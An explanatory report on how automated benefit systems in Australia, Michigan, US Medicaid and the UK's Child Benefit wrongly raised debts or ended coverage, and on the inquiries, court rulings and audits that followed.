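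Under the same document, a state can't use quarterly totals as proof of an overpayment. It may spread wages over a pay period of up to a month if it has tried twice to get weekly figures and lets the claimant rebut the result. This limits the error but doesn't remove it, because a person can lose a job mid-month.

The guidance still allows software to establish an ordinary overpayment, without a fraud finding or a penalty, if the claimant does not reply and the employer has supplied enough detail for each week. States may also start collecting before an appeal is over unless their own law forbids it.

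### How Robodebt worked

Australians who receive unemployment or student benefits report their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the government's benefit service. Employers report wages to the tax office, which has a total for each July-to-June tax year. From 2015 to 2019 the government compared the two in a scheme known as Robodebt. If the tax figure was higher, Centrelink asked the person to explain the difference. If the person did not reply or could not produce payslips, the system calculated a debt by spreading the annual figure evenly over the fortnights.

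Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight. A claimant may earn A$100 in a fortnight without losing anything, and every further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. A woman without work receives the full benefit from July to December and correctly reports no earnings. In January she finds a job at A$2,000 a fortnight, tells Centrelink and stops claiming. By the end of June she has earned A$26,000, and her employer correctly reports this to the tax office.

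| Per fortnight | July–December | January–June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual wages | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Wages after averaging (A$26,000 ÷ 26) | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$500 | none claimed |
| Benefit due on her actual wages | A$500 | none claimed |
| Benefit due on averaged wages | A$50 | none claimed |
| Apparent overpayment | A$450 | none |

With averaged wages of A$1,000, her benefit falls by half of A$900, from A$500 to A$50. Over 13 fortnights she appears to owe 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, nearly everything she received. Both records are accurate and belong to the right person. The debt comes entirely from the assumption that she earned the same amount all year.

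That assumption is reasonable for people in steady jobs, but they seldom claim unemployment benefit. Someone who claims for part of a year and works for the rest almost always has uneven earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the later public inquiry, makes a similar point about students in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. The academic year does not match the tax year, so the annual total for a student who finishes a course and starts work covers both periods.

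An annual mismatch could still have been a useful reason to ask questions. In the example, Centrelink's own file shows that the woman stopped claiming in January because she had found a job, so a staff member who read it could have closed the case in minutes. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand, according to the Royal Commission's overview, which the legal blog barnoldlaw reproduces in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Robodebt removed those checks and left claimants to find the payslips.

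The scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or about A$4,000 each, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a public inquiry. The paper also reports that the government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000. Even on the lower count, the scheme raised debts against nearly 100,000 people a year, about five times as many as staff had previously reviewed each year.

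In 2016 parliament removed the six-year limit on recovering such debts, so claimants might also have to account for wages from long ago, just as they became responsible for finding their old payslips.

### Legal advice and tribunal defeats

In 2014, before Robodebt began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that social security law did not allow the government to calculate debts by averaging. The proposal that went to ministers the next year nevertheless stated that no change in the law was necessary. In 2018 an outside law firm also concluded, in draft advice, that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version.

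Claimants who went to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to many rulings against averaging at the tribunal's first level. Each ruling settled only one person's debt. The tribunal did not publish first-level rulings on benefits, so other claimants could not cite them. The government did not appeal to the second level, where a defeat would have been public.

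Terry Carney, who had ruled against Robodebt as a member of the tribunal, says in *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) that the government "gamed" this form of review. He estimates that it corrected only 0.05% of Robodebts. He is a critic with a personal history in the matter, but the course of events supports him. Robodebt had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept averaging incomes until November 2019, when it was facing a challenge in the Federal Court.

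According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, in 2020 the Australian government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on income averaging. The judge who approved the settlement called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" that should have been obvious to the senior officials in charge.

### The Royal Commission and later reforms

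A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Many of the 57 recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) answer a particular failure:

- Every proposal for a new policy should state whether it needs a change in the law, and include any legal advice on that point.
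- Departments should finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not.
- The tribunal's successor should publish first-level benefit rulings that involve significant points of law, and officials should bring important ones to the attention of senior staff.
- Agencies should explain in plain language where they use automated decisions, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms.
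- The six-year limit on recovering debts should return.
- Staff should not start or continue collecting a debt while somebody is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows them to.

Since December 2020, Australian claimants have reported wages in the fortnight they are paid rather than earned, which makes their reports easier to compare with payroll records. In October 2024, the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal.

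The 2020 settlement had included about A$112 million in compensation on top of the refunds and cancelled debts. Evidence from the Royal Commission allowed the claimants to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) published the findings of its investigation into six people the Royal Commission had referred to it.

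### Correcting debts one by one or all at once

Michigan and Australia made much the same mistake but corrected it in opposite ways. Michigan reviewed more than 62,000 cases individually, finishing two years after it switched off the automatic decisions. Individual review let the agency drop a fraud penalty while still asking for repayment of a genuine overpayment. But the agency needed information from employers and claimants about weeks that were years in the past, and people remained under accusation until someone reviewed their case.

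Australia cancelled every debt that relied on income averaging. Some of the people billed had probably been overpaid and no longer had to return the money. Averaging could not identify them, so it was reasonable to accept that loss in order to clear hundreds of thousands of people without making each of them prove a case.

Agencies can also let people correct a mismatch before it becomes a debt. Carney contrasts Robodebt with Sweden's student benefits, where case officers explained differences in annual income and gave students an immediate chance to correct wrong information.

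The Royal Commission's rule against collecting disputed debts protects only people who know about the debt. It would have protected Bauserman, who protested on time, but not Kristen Mendyk, another of the claimants in Cahoo's case. She had moved, and says she learned of the fraud findings against her only in 2017, when she tried to make a new claim. Between May 2014 and July 2016 the agency took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages, although several of its letters came back undelivered from the end of 2014. She accepts that she had reported a wrong amount, but says it was a mistake. To protect people in her position, the agency would have to stop collection automatically when a letter was returned, just as it had started collection automatically when a questionnaire went unanswered.

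## United States: Medicaid renewals decided by software

Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes. The federal government and the states share the cost, and each state has its own computer system for deciding who qualifies. States must recheck most enrollees' eligibility every 12 months. People who don't return a renewal form can lose their health insurance, whereas those who didn't answer a letter in the Michigan and Australian cases could end up with a debt.

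### Renewal without a form

Federal rules require states to look first at reliable information they already have, such as wage records. If this information shows that somebody still qualifies, the state renews their insurance without asking them for anything, which is called automatic or *ex parte* renewal. CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023), an announcement by the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, describes it as one of the strongest tools states have for keeping eligible people enrolled.

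Suppose a state's databases can confirm the eligibility of 70% of the people who still qualify, and the other 30% get a form. If a fifth of those who get a form fail to return it, 6% of eligible people lose their insurance. If everyone had to return a form and the same share failed to, 20% would lose their insurance. A gap in the databases doesn't end anyone's coverage by itself, because the person can still return the form.

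States suspended most of these checks during the pandemic and restarted them in April 2023, when the federal government asked them to review everybody within about a year. By September they had dropped more than 7 million people, according to PBS's *Medicaid coverage restored to about a half million people after computer errors*. Some no longer qualified, for instance because they earned more than before the pandemic, but others still did, and their states had the data to show it.

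### One test for a whole household

Medicaid's income limits differ from person to person and are often higher for children than for their parents. States must therefore decide each person's eligibility separately. In 2023, many states' software instead checked whether it could renew the whole household.

Suppose a state covers parents in a household of four up to an income of $45,000 a year, and children up to $70,000. Wage records show that one such household now earns $50,000.

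| Person | Income limit | Testing each person | Testing the household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | $45,000 | Gets a form | Gets a form |
| Father | $45,000 | Gets a form | Gets a form |
| Daughter, 9 | $70,000 | Renewed automatically | Loses insurance if nobody returns the form |
| Son, 4 | $70,000 | Renewed automatically | Loses insurance if nobody returns the form |

The parents know they earn too much to qualify, so they may see no reason to return the form. But the form now also covers their two children, and if the parents don't return it, the state ends the children's insurance, even though it could have confirmed their eligibility from its own records.

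The same thing can happen when the parents do qualify. The state may need a document that concerns only the father, such as proof of his immigration status. If 10% of people have such a gap in their records, and the gaps are independent, a state that tests each person separately sends forms to 10% of people, while a state that tests whole households sends them to 34% of families of four (1 − 0.9⁴).

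On 30 August 2023, CMS wrote to every state describing the error and requiring each to report whether its system had it. By 21 September, 29 states and Washington, D.C., had reported that theirs did, according to HFMA's *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries*. Nearly 500,000 children and adults were due to get their insurance back.

Some of the 30 expected to repair their software within days, but others needed several months. CMS therefore required them to stop removing the people affected over missing forms or documents, unless they could ensure that no eligible person lost insurance because of the fault. This made continued coverage the default when the software failed, so the harm could stop before the repairs were finished.

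The half million figure probably undercounts the people who lost insurance because automatic renewal did not work properly. It relies on states' own reports, and Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (2023) notes that it leaves out Texas. Texas said it checked each person's eligibility separately, but it was renewing almost nobody automatically and had already ended the insurance of 500,000 to 750,000 children. Georgia admitted the fault but had not yet worked out how many people it affected.

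### How Tennessee's system lost track of people

Tennessee's Medicaid programme, TennCare, insures about 1.7 million people. In 2019 it launched the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System (TEDS), which the consulting company Deloitte designed, built and still maintains. TEDS replaced two systems that could not make eligibility decisions automatically. It could draw on state and federal databases and often approve an application or renewal overnight.

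People who lost their insurance sued in 2020. After a five-day trial, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found in *A.M.C. v. Smith* (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2024) that programming errors and design defects had kept TennCare from consistently considering every category under which a person might qualify.

Many of the errors affected people who receive or used to receive Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal payment to poor people who are old, blind or disabled. Anyone on SSI automatically qualifies for TennCare. Some people who lose SSI can keep their Medicaid under special rules that ignore part of their other income. TEDS did not reliably load the markers that identified these people, so until 2020 staff had to look for them in other agencies' data, and did not always do so.

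Michael Hill qualified as a "disabled adult child", meaning his disability began before age 22. When TennCare moved his file into TEDS, the software put him in a different group of former SSI recipients. The rules for that group ignored less of his income, so his income appeared too high. His sister appealed in May 2019, but TennCare did not correct his category until April 2020. In 2021 it wrongly stopped paying his premiums for Medicare, the separate federal health insurance for older and disabled people.

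TennCare ended Carlissa Caudill's insurance in September 2019, saying that she belonged to no eligible group. Caudill, who has severe lung disease, received SSI throughout, but the questionnaire TennCare had sent her did not ask about it. A call-centre worker suggested that she reapply. She did so twice, and TennCare refused her both times for the same reason. Reapplying does not help if the software reaches the same wrong conclusion from the same data. TennCare found the SSI payments only after the Tennessee Justice Center, a legal aid group, wrote to say she received them.

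These and other cases led TennCare to introduce a safeguard in 2020. If its data show that someone has stopped receiving SSI, it now asks the Social Security Administration, which holds the source record, to confirm this before using it to deny coverage. This check can catch a mistake even if the enrollee doesn't notice it.

TennCare also linked some people to the wrong household. In the old system, DiJuana Davis and her five children shared a case number with another family, and TennCare merged the two families during the move to TEDS. The error came from a number that should have belonged to only one family, unlike the false matches in Telangana, which came from similar names.

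The merger gave Davis's family the wrong address, so she never saw TennCare's requests for information. When she didn't reply, TEDS ended the insurance of all six on 26 August 2019. Davis found out three days later, when she rang the call centre. A worker wrongly told her she could only submit a new application, when she could still appeal. TennCare admitted the error on 17 October and paid for the gap retroactively.

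By then she had missed an operation that TennCare had already approved. When she tried again to have it, she couldn't because she was pregnant, and she had serious complications that the operation would have prevented. Retroactive insurance can pay old bills but can't provide treatment at the time a patient needed it.

TennCare could not tell which other families it had put in the wrong household and relied on them to appeal or reapply. Families whose letters went to somebody else's address were the least likely to do so.

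Another defect was the reverse of the 2023 household fault. When TEDS gave parents Transitional Medicaid, temporary insurance for families whose circumstances have changed, it did not automatically give it to their children. Samantha Turner and her husband kept their insurance, but two of their three children were refused. Their son Jackson had already lost his in 2018, after the family did not return a renewal packet that his mother says never came. He was uninsured for 19 months, and TennCare backdated his insurance by less than five months.

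The ruling does not give an error rate for TEDS. The lawyers chose the named plaintiffs because their cases had gone wrong, so those cases cannot show how often the system failed. But TennCare officials acknowledged the defects at trial, and a programming error affects everyone whose data trigger it.

### Notices that hid the way back

TennCare's letters made these errors harder to correct. In every decision notice, TennCare stated that it had looked at the person "for different kinds of coverage". Hill's sister took this to mean it had considered him as a disabled adult child. The court found the statement misleading because TEDS did not consistently check all the categories.

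Until December 2022, TennCare notices ending someone's coverage cited a 95-page collection of eligibility rules without identifying the rule that applied. More than 179,000 people received such a notice. TennCare's director of member services admitted that federal law required a specific citation, but said other changes to the system had seemed more urgent.

The notices also left out two ways to recover insurance:

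- People who sent in missing papers within 90 days could have their insurance restored and backdated if they were eligible.
- People who missed the 40-day deadline for an appeal could still appeal if they had good cause, such as a serious illness.

TennCare said that mentioning either could encourage people to delay. The concern is reasonable, since somebody who appeals late may be uninsured in the meantime, but the judge saw no persuasive evidence that people would delay. From April to December 2023, TennCare's lawyers accepted about 95% of the good-cause requests that reached them, although TennCare did not accept "I never received the letter" as a good cause.

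Appealing on time did not guarantee a hearing either. About 70% of appeals ended before TennCare's lawyers reviewed them. For the rest, the lawyers first decided whether there was a "valid factual dispute", meaning an alleged mistake that would change the result if the person was right. If they saw none, they asked the person to explain what TennCare had got wrong, and closed the appeal if the answer did not satisfy them. Caudill lost her first appeal this way. She knew she was ill and poor, but could not have known that the software had overlooked her SSI.

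Screening can avoid hearings about rules that are not open to dispute. In these cases, however, TennCare required people to identify an error that only its staff could see.

### What the court ordered

On 26 August 2024 Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled that TennCare had violated the Medicaid Act, the constitutional right to due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The judge wrote that people should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to receive benefits the law gives them. The plaintiffs won at least partly on ten of the fifteen issues. They failed to prove others, including a claim that TennCare gave disabled people too little in-person help.

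The ruling established liability but did not restore anyone's coverage. The plaintiffs had asked the court to reinstate everyone who had lost coverage since March 2019 and was still without it, until TennCare had reviewed them properly. The judge instead sent both sides to mediation to work out what TennCare would have to do, according to Selendy Gay (2024), one of the law firms representing the plaintiffs.

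At TennCare's request, and with the plaintiffs' agreement, the court then clarified that the ruling was not a final judgment, so TennCare could not yet appeal. Under the *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024), the time limit for an appeal begins only when the court enters a final judgment after successful mediation or, if mediation fails, when any further proceedings end.

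TennCare had already replaced the 95-page citation during the lawsuit. It had also reworded a passage that had told people they could have a hearing only if they thought TennCare had made "a mistake about a fact". But it did not send a corrected notice to the 5,238 people who had received the old wording.

### One contractor in several states

States often buy eligibility systems from the same few companies. If a company reuses its code, a mistake in one state can appear in others.

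Suppose ten states each write their own renewal software, and each has a 10% chance of making a particular error. On average one state will make it, and almost certainly not all ten will. If all ten use the same code, the average is still one, but there is a 90% chance that no state has the error and a 10% chance that every state does. If every state has it, none can notice the problem by comparing its results with a neighbour's. But one repair to shared code can help all ten, provided the company tells its other customers and their contracts let them install it quickly.

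There is little evidence that this has happened in Medicaid. TDMR's *Judge Rules Thousands Illegally Booted off Tennessee Medicaid by Deloitte System*, a post on an advocacy blog, notes that Deloitte also developed Texas's eligibility system, which is the subject of a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission. That doesn't show the two systems share a fault. The Tennessee ruling also found that a TennCare official, not Deloitte, had the final say on TEDS's design.

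The 30 reports of the household fault also do not prove that the states had the same code. Families usually apply together, so different programmers could have made the same mistake of treating a family's members as one case. Regulators would need to know which modules each state uses, and when it received updates, to tell whether the fault came from shared code or separate mistakes. CMS did not need this information in 2023 because it asked every state about the error, but having it would help regulators warn the affected states sooner.

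### Work requirements from 2027

The federal budget law of 2025 adds a Medicaid condition for many adults aged 19 to 64. From January 2027 they must work, volunteer or take part in a work programme for at least 80 hours a month, study at least half-time, combine these activities, or earn above a set monthly income. The requirement applies mainly in states that have extended Medicaid to nearly all adults on low incomes. Families USA (2026), a consumer group, counts 40 such states plus Washington, D.C., and gives their Medicaid income limit for a single person as $22,025 a year.

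The law exempts several groups, including pregnant women, members of Native American tribes and veterans with total disability ratings (Franco 2026, *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Medicaid Community Engagement Requirements*). States must check compliance at least every six months or at renewal, and can check more often (Niasse 2026, *US agency announces interim guidance on Medicaid work requirements*). Each extra check adds a risk that people who meet the requirement will fail to prove it.

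CMS wants states to look for proof in reliable data they already hold before asking people for documents. Wage records are the obvious place to start, but they show earnings, while the main requirement is in hours. They may also cover too long a period to show what someone earned each month. Suppose the income threshold is $600 a month and a cleaner earns $750 in January, $750 in February and nothing in March. Her quarterly total of $1,500 averages $500 a month, so she appears to fail in all three months although she passed in two. Averaging caused the same kind of error in Michigan and Australia.

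Other qualifying activities, such as cleaning private homes for cash or volunteering at a food bank, may not appear in any database the state can search. If the state can't verify a person's hours, it must send a notice and give them 30 days to show that they meet the requirement or are exempt (The Washington Times, 2026). Someone who misses the letter can lose their insurance even though they have done the hours.

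A disability record exempts its holder only if the state finds it, and in Tennessee TEDS failed to load similar markers for months. In September 2026 Medicaid enrollees sued over the federal work-requirement rule, arguing that it unlawfully narrows protection for medically frail people (DiAntonio 2026, *Medicaid Enrollees Challenge Rule Threatening Coverage for People With Serious Health Conditions*). A judge had already refused several states' request to pause the rule, finding no convincing evidence that it would irreparably harm them, but that case continues (Olsen 2026, *Judge rejects states’ bid to pause Medicaid work requirements*).

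CMS expected 2.3 million people to lose Medicaid in 2027 and 3.1 to 3.3 million a year after that. The Urban Institute, a research group, projected between 4.9 and 10.1 million for 2028. Neither estimate includes a count of how many of these people would be working or exempt, which depends on how well the data matching works and how many people answer the letters.

According to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, technology companies have promised states more than $600 million in discounted and free services to update their systems, and some states are giving part of the extra work to AI tools. Many states will therefore be changing their software at the same time to meet the same deadline, possibly with the same suppliers.

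### Nebraska's early start and the federal delay

Nebraska introduced the Medicaid work reporting requirement eight months early and shared its first data with its Medicaid advisory committee in September 2026. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) attributes the growing coverage losses to red tape. In November, *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (Galewitz, 2026) reached the same conclusion. Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) describes a cancer patient who learned that he had lost his insurance.

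Some people who lose Medicaid over paperwork may not have been eligible for it. Someone who doesn't reply may be working, exempt from the work requirement, or neither, and the state's file looks the same in each case.

On 13 November CMS gave the other states the option of a "hold harmless" period until 30 June 2027. The states have until 11 December to decide. Those that take the option will still check whether people meet the work requirement, but will not deny or end anyone's coverage solely for failing it. By 20 November four states, including California and Connecticut, planned to delay enforcement (Casolo, 2026, *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement*).

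CMS also encourages states to test how their systems handle missing, outdated and conflicting information. The delay lets them test on real cases without ending anyone's coverage. A state could list everyone its software would have removed and call a few hundred of them to find out how many were working or exempt. That would give it an estimate of its wrongful exclusion rate before the rule took effect, which neither Michigan nor Tennessee had.

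## United Kingdom: child benefit stopped on travel data

From March to December 2024, Britain's tax authority, HMRC, tested the use of flight records to find people who had moved abroad but still received Child Benefit. The results were good enough for HMRC to expand the scheme in August 2025, but it changed the procedure first. Within three months it had stopped payments to 23,794 claimants, most of whom were entitled to them. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, describes both stages in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

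### From a flight booking to a stopped payment

HMRC pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families. In 2026–27 it is worth £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. Claimants must normally live in the UK, and they are supposed to tell HMRC if they move abroad. If they don't, HMRC may have no contact with them between the first claim and the child's 16th birthday, so wrong payments can continue for years. HMRC first estimated, cautiously, that it lost £10 million to £30 million a year this way. Total fraud and error in Child Benefit was £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of spending.

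The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, holds data that could reveal such moves, because airlines must send it passengers' details before each international flight. The rollout linked the two departments as follows:

1. HMRC sent the Home Office claimants' names, National Insurance numbers, birth dates and addresses.
2. The Home Office matched these with its passenger data and returned a list of claimants who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.
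3. HMRC removed some of them, such as people who had died or no longer received the benefit.
4. It opened an enquiry into each of the others and suspended their payments at once.
5. It wrote to them asking for proof that they lived in the UK, and gave them a month to reply.
6. It then restored the payments or ended them. People who did not reply lost the benefit, though they could ask HMRC to reconsider and then appeal.

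The source record in this chain shows that somebody intended to take a flight, so a passenger who cancels at the last minute can still appear to have left. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who never boarded because their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

Records of return journeys could also be missing. At first the matching used only flight data, so a family could appear to have stayed abroad if it flew to France and came home by ferry, or flew out of Belfast and returned through Dublin and across the land border. The UK does not collect border control data on people leaving, and its data on people arriving were not on the systems the Home Office used to share data.

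HMRC treated a booking with no recorded return as a sign of a long absence. The Home Office had advised that the travel data could not by themselves determine where anyone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries. But HMRC's procedure was to stop child benefit payments when it opened an enquiry.

### The 2024 pilot

The Digital Economy Act, which allowed the two departments to share the data, required a pilot. HMRC sent details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and the Home Office returned 4,262 of them. HMRC removed 79 for reasons such as death. Experienced staff then looked up the other 4,183 in the payroll tax system, Pay As You Earn (PAYE), and removed 527 who appeared to have kept a job in the UK during or after the supposed absence. This took some judgement because a payroll entry may be a pension, or the salary of someone whose employer operates internationally.

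HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 and found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. It estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in incorrect payments, and that a full scheme would prevent about £14 of fraud and error for every £1 it cost.

These figures changed as claimants challenged the decisions. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* gives earlier figures of 2,600 people removed and £17 million saved. The auditors count 2,245 people, about 14% fewer. That matches the share of ineligibility decisions that, according to The Detail, claimants later overturned on appeal.

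HMRC saw the high rate of ineligible claims as a reason to suspend payments immediately. But the pilot had also stopped payments to 1,411 eligible claimants, more than a third of those it investigated. In its equality assessment, HMRC described the effect on such people as a "small additional administrational burden" and considered it preferable to asking every claimant to reconfirm their eligibility from time to time. That comparison is fair on paperwork, but it leaves out the income eligible claimants lost when their payments stopped. HMRC could ask everyone to reconfirm without stopping payments first.

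### Three changes before the rollout

HMRC staff agreed two changes at a workshop in May 2025, and a third happened without anyone at HMRC noticing.

The most damaging change was moving the payroll check to the end of the enquiry. HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from tax credits, a benefit that had just closed, but they were not available in time. It used temporary staff instead and considered the check too complicated for them. Payroll records could still help claimants get their money back after a wrongful suspension, but no longer prevented one.

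Staff also wrote a longer letter for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Some people who move there keep their Child Benefit under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and the pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to identify them. The new letter had 14 pages and 73 questions, up from 14 questions in the pilot. HMRC sent it to everyone with a matched journey to those countries, whatever their nationality, and believes these people were the majority of claimants in the rollout. It had not tested the letter or consulted its own customer service specialists.

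Claimants had to send three months of bank statements, a letter from the child's school or nursery, medical records, and tickets showing when they had left and returned. Someone who had cancelled the trip would have no return ticket.

The Home Office's matching now covered absences over the previous five years instead of the last 12 months, a change HMRC discovered only after the rollout had begun. The share of claimants matched was about the same as in the pilot, so nothing had seemed wrong. But an absence that ended in 2022 is weak evidence of where a parent lives in 2025, and the longer period also made HMRC more likely to investigate parents for time they had spent abroad before their child was born.

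No single official was responsible for the scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risks of the changes. A cross-government board had reviewed the pilot, and in July 2025 HMRC received final approval to continue sharing the data. HMRC had not told the board about its planned changes. The rules did not require it to, because the board's remit covered data sharing but not what HMRC did with the results. The approval therefore relied on evidence from a procedure that HMRC had already decided to change.

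### Six weeks of rapid growth

HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week in August and early September. When it began to scale up in mid-September, it had opened about 2,000 and closed only about 240, so it knew little about how the new procedure was working. It opened 1,438 enquiries in the week of 15 September and 4,024 in the week of 6 October.

Around the middle of October, a growing number of calls from claimants alerted HMRC to the problem. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole had not risen, and HMRC had set no targets or direct measures for how the scheme treated claimants. Even after these calls, HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week. According to the auditors' weekly figures, about 5,600 suspensions, nearly a quarter of the total, took place between 20 October and the end of the month, when HMRC stopped opening new enquiries.

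HMRC told the auditors that it had not automated these decisions and that staff followed guidance when suspending each payment. Staff involvement gave claimants little protection, because the procedure required staff to suspend payments before hearing from the claimant. Michigan's examiners similarly had to apply the software's rules.

HMRC changed the procedure within two to four weeks of the problems emerging. It trained the temporary staff to run a simpler version of the payroll check, and by mid-November this had restored 5,327 payments automatically. Other claimants could confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents, and everyone got four more weeks to reply. HMRC also apologised and backdated the payments it restored. Since the staff learned the simpler check within weeks, HMRC could probably have used one from the start.

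Many families waited much longer than a month. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long it took, on average, to restore a payment. Its chief executive wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee that HMRC had confirmed 12,800 claimants as eligible by December 2025 and 14,400 by 27 July 2026 (Marks, 2026). Another 1,600 were therefore confirmed between those dates, some after HMRC had first ruled against them.

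### What the rollout found

The pilot's 61% excludes people the payroll check had already removed, so it cannot be compared with the rollout, where the check came later. The National Audit Office therefore counts everyone HMRC would have investigated if there had been no payroll check. The figures are from April 2026.

| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
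| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

Eligible claimants and those removed by the payroll check together made up 46% of the pilot and 59% of the rollout.

If the payroll check had come first, it could have spared about 5,300 people a suspension. The other 8,829 would probably have lost their payments under the pilot's procedure too. This split is approximate because HMRC could not completely separate people cleared by payroll records from those who had sent evidence, as Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026) told Parliament in January in *Child Benefit*. Suspending people before asking them for evidence therefore did more harm than moving the payroll check to after the suspension.

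Moving the check also does not explain why the ineligible share fell from 54% to 38%, because both percentages include the people the check removed. HMRC says the share fell because confirming by telephone was easier than sending documents. The auditors agree that this probably lowered the standard of evidence, and the simpler payroll check also favoured claimants. If these changes fully explain the fall, HMRC restored payments to some people who had left the country. The five-year matching period may also have lowered the share by flagging more people who had been away but had since come home.

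The 38% could also be wrong in the other direction. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, and the audit does not report how many of the people it counts as ineligible were non-repliers. Some of them may have been living in the UK and missed the letter or given up on the form.

The results in Northern Ireland were much worse. According to Marks, HMRC investigated 826 claimants there and found 744 eligible, so nine out of ten suspensions were wrong. Because so few claimants emigrate, even an uncommon gap in the travel data can flag mostly residents, and people in Northern Ireland commonly return home through Dublin.

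### Why the published counts differ

Official figures for the number of people wrongly suspended range from "over 8000" to about 17,000.

| Published | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | About 17,000 | Restored payments, but HMRC had wrongly included cases it never opened |
| March 2026 | 13,700 | Claimants confirmed as eligible, with about 500 cases still open |
| June 2026, press release | Over 8,000 | Apparently only the 8,829 found eligible after an enquiry |
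| June 2026, audit report | 14,156 | The 8,829 plus the 5,327 whose payments the payroll check restored |
| September 2026 | About 14,400 | Claimants confirmed as eligible by 27 July, with about 100 cases still open |

Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported the January figure, which implied that 71% of the suspensions were wrong. HMRC's analysts then checked the data, and a letter corrected the figure. Beyond the Vote's summary of that letter, *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), explains that HMRC had included people it had assessed but never investigated. The National Audit Office's press release gives the lowest number, 8,000, and describes these people as genuine claimants suspended without warning. That description also fits the 5,327 people whom the payroll check cleared later.

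The best figure for the number of people found to be eligible is 14,400, or 61% of the cases closed by July. HMRC had expected far fewer. In an internal document obtained by The Detail, it forecast that 64% of the people suspended would turn out to be ineligible.

Early results were also misleading because eligible people's cases tended to close first. In December 2025 only 8% of closed cases were ineligible, but by February 2026 the share was 41%. Eligible people had reason to reply quickly, and the payroll check cleared many of them at once, while HMRC had to wait for deadlines to pass before ruling on people who did not answer.

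### Savings, compensation and the auditors' verdict

HMRC calculates that the first rollout saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had expected in the first year. The £60 million works out at about £6,300 per ineligible claimant, or four and a half years of Child Benefit for one child, so it must include several years of payments. It does not subtract the cost of running and repairing the scheme, which HMRC had not yet calculated.

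By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. Fewer than one in 250 of those whose payments were wrongly suspended received compensation. Claimants had to show financial loss or distress, and HMRC says that compensation depends mainly on complaints. HMRC cites the low compensation and the low number of complaints as signs that claimants' experience was not so bad, but it also handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout, and claimants told journalists of stress, sudden loss of income and demands for repayment.

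Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, concluded that HMRC "did not strike the right balance" between finding fraud and managing the effects on claimants. The auditors still consider the savings significant and the use of travel data innovative, and they want HMRC to keep trying new approaches despite this experience. They also recommend that HMRC reassess the risks if it cannot get the staff it planned for, decide how much risk it will accept, and measure how claimants fare as well as how much fraud it finds.

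A rough calculation suggests that HMRC could have kept most of the savings with much less harm. If it had given everyone a month to reply before suspending payments, the 9,300 ineligible claimants would have received one more month of benefit. At current rates, that would have cost £1.1 million if each had one child and £1.8 million if each had two, or 2 to 3% of the £60 million. HMRC could also have tried to recover the money as an overpayment.

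### The restart in March 2026

Under the new procedure, which began in March 2026, HMRC keeps paying claimants for a month while it waits for their reply. If they do not reply, it suspends payments and allows another month before deciding whether to end the benefit.

HMRC also checks payroll records before contacting anyone, and the Home Office's matching now includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys. The scheme excludes people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and children born after the absence. Claimants need two kinds of evidence instead of four, and can submit it online since April. The long questionnaire goes only to people whose first reply suggests that the withdrawal agreement may cover them.

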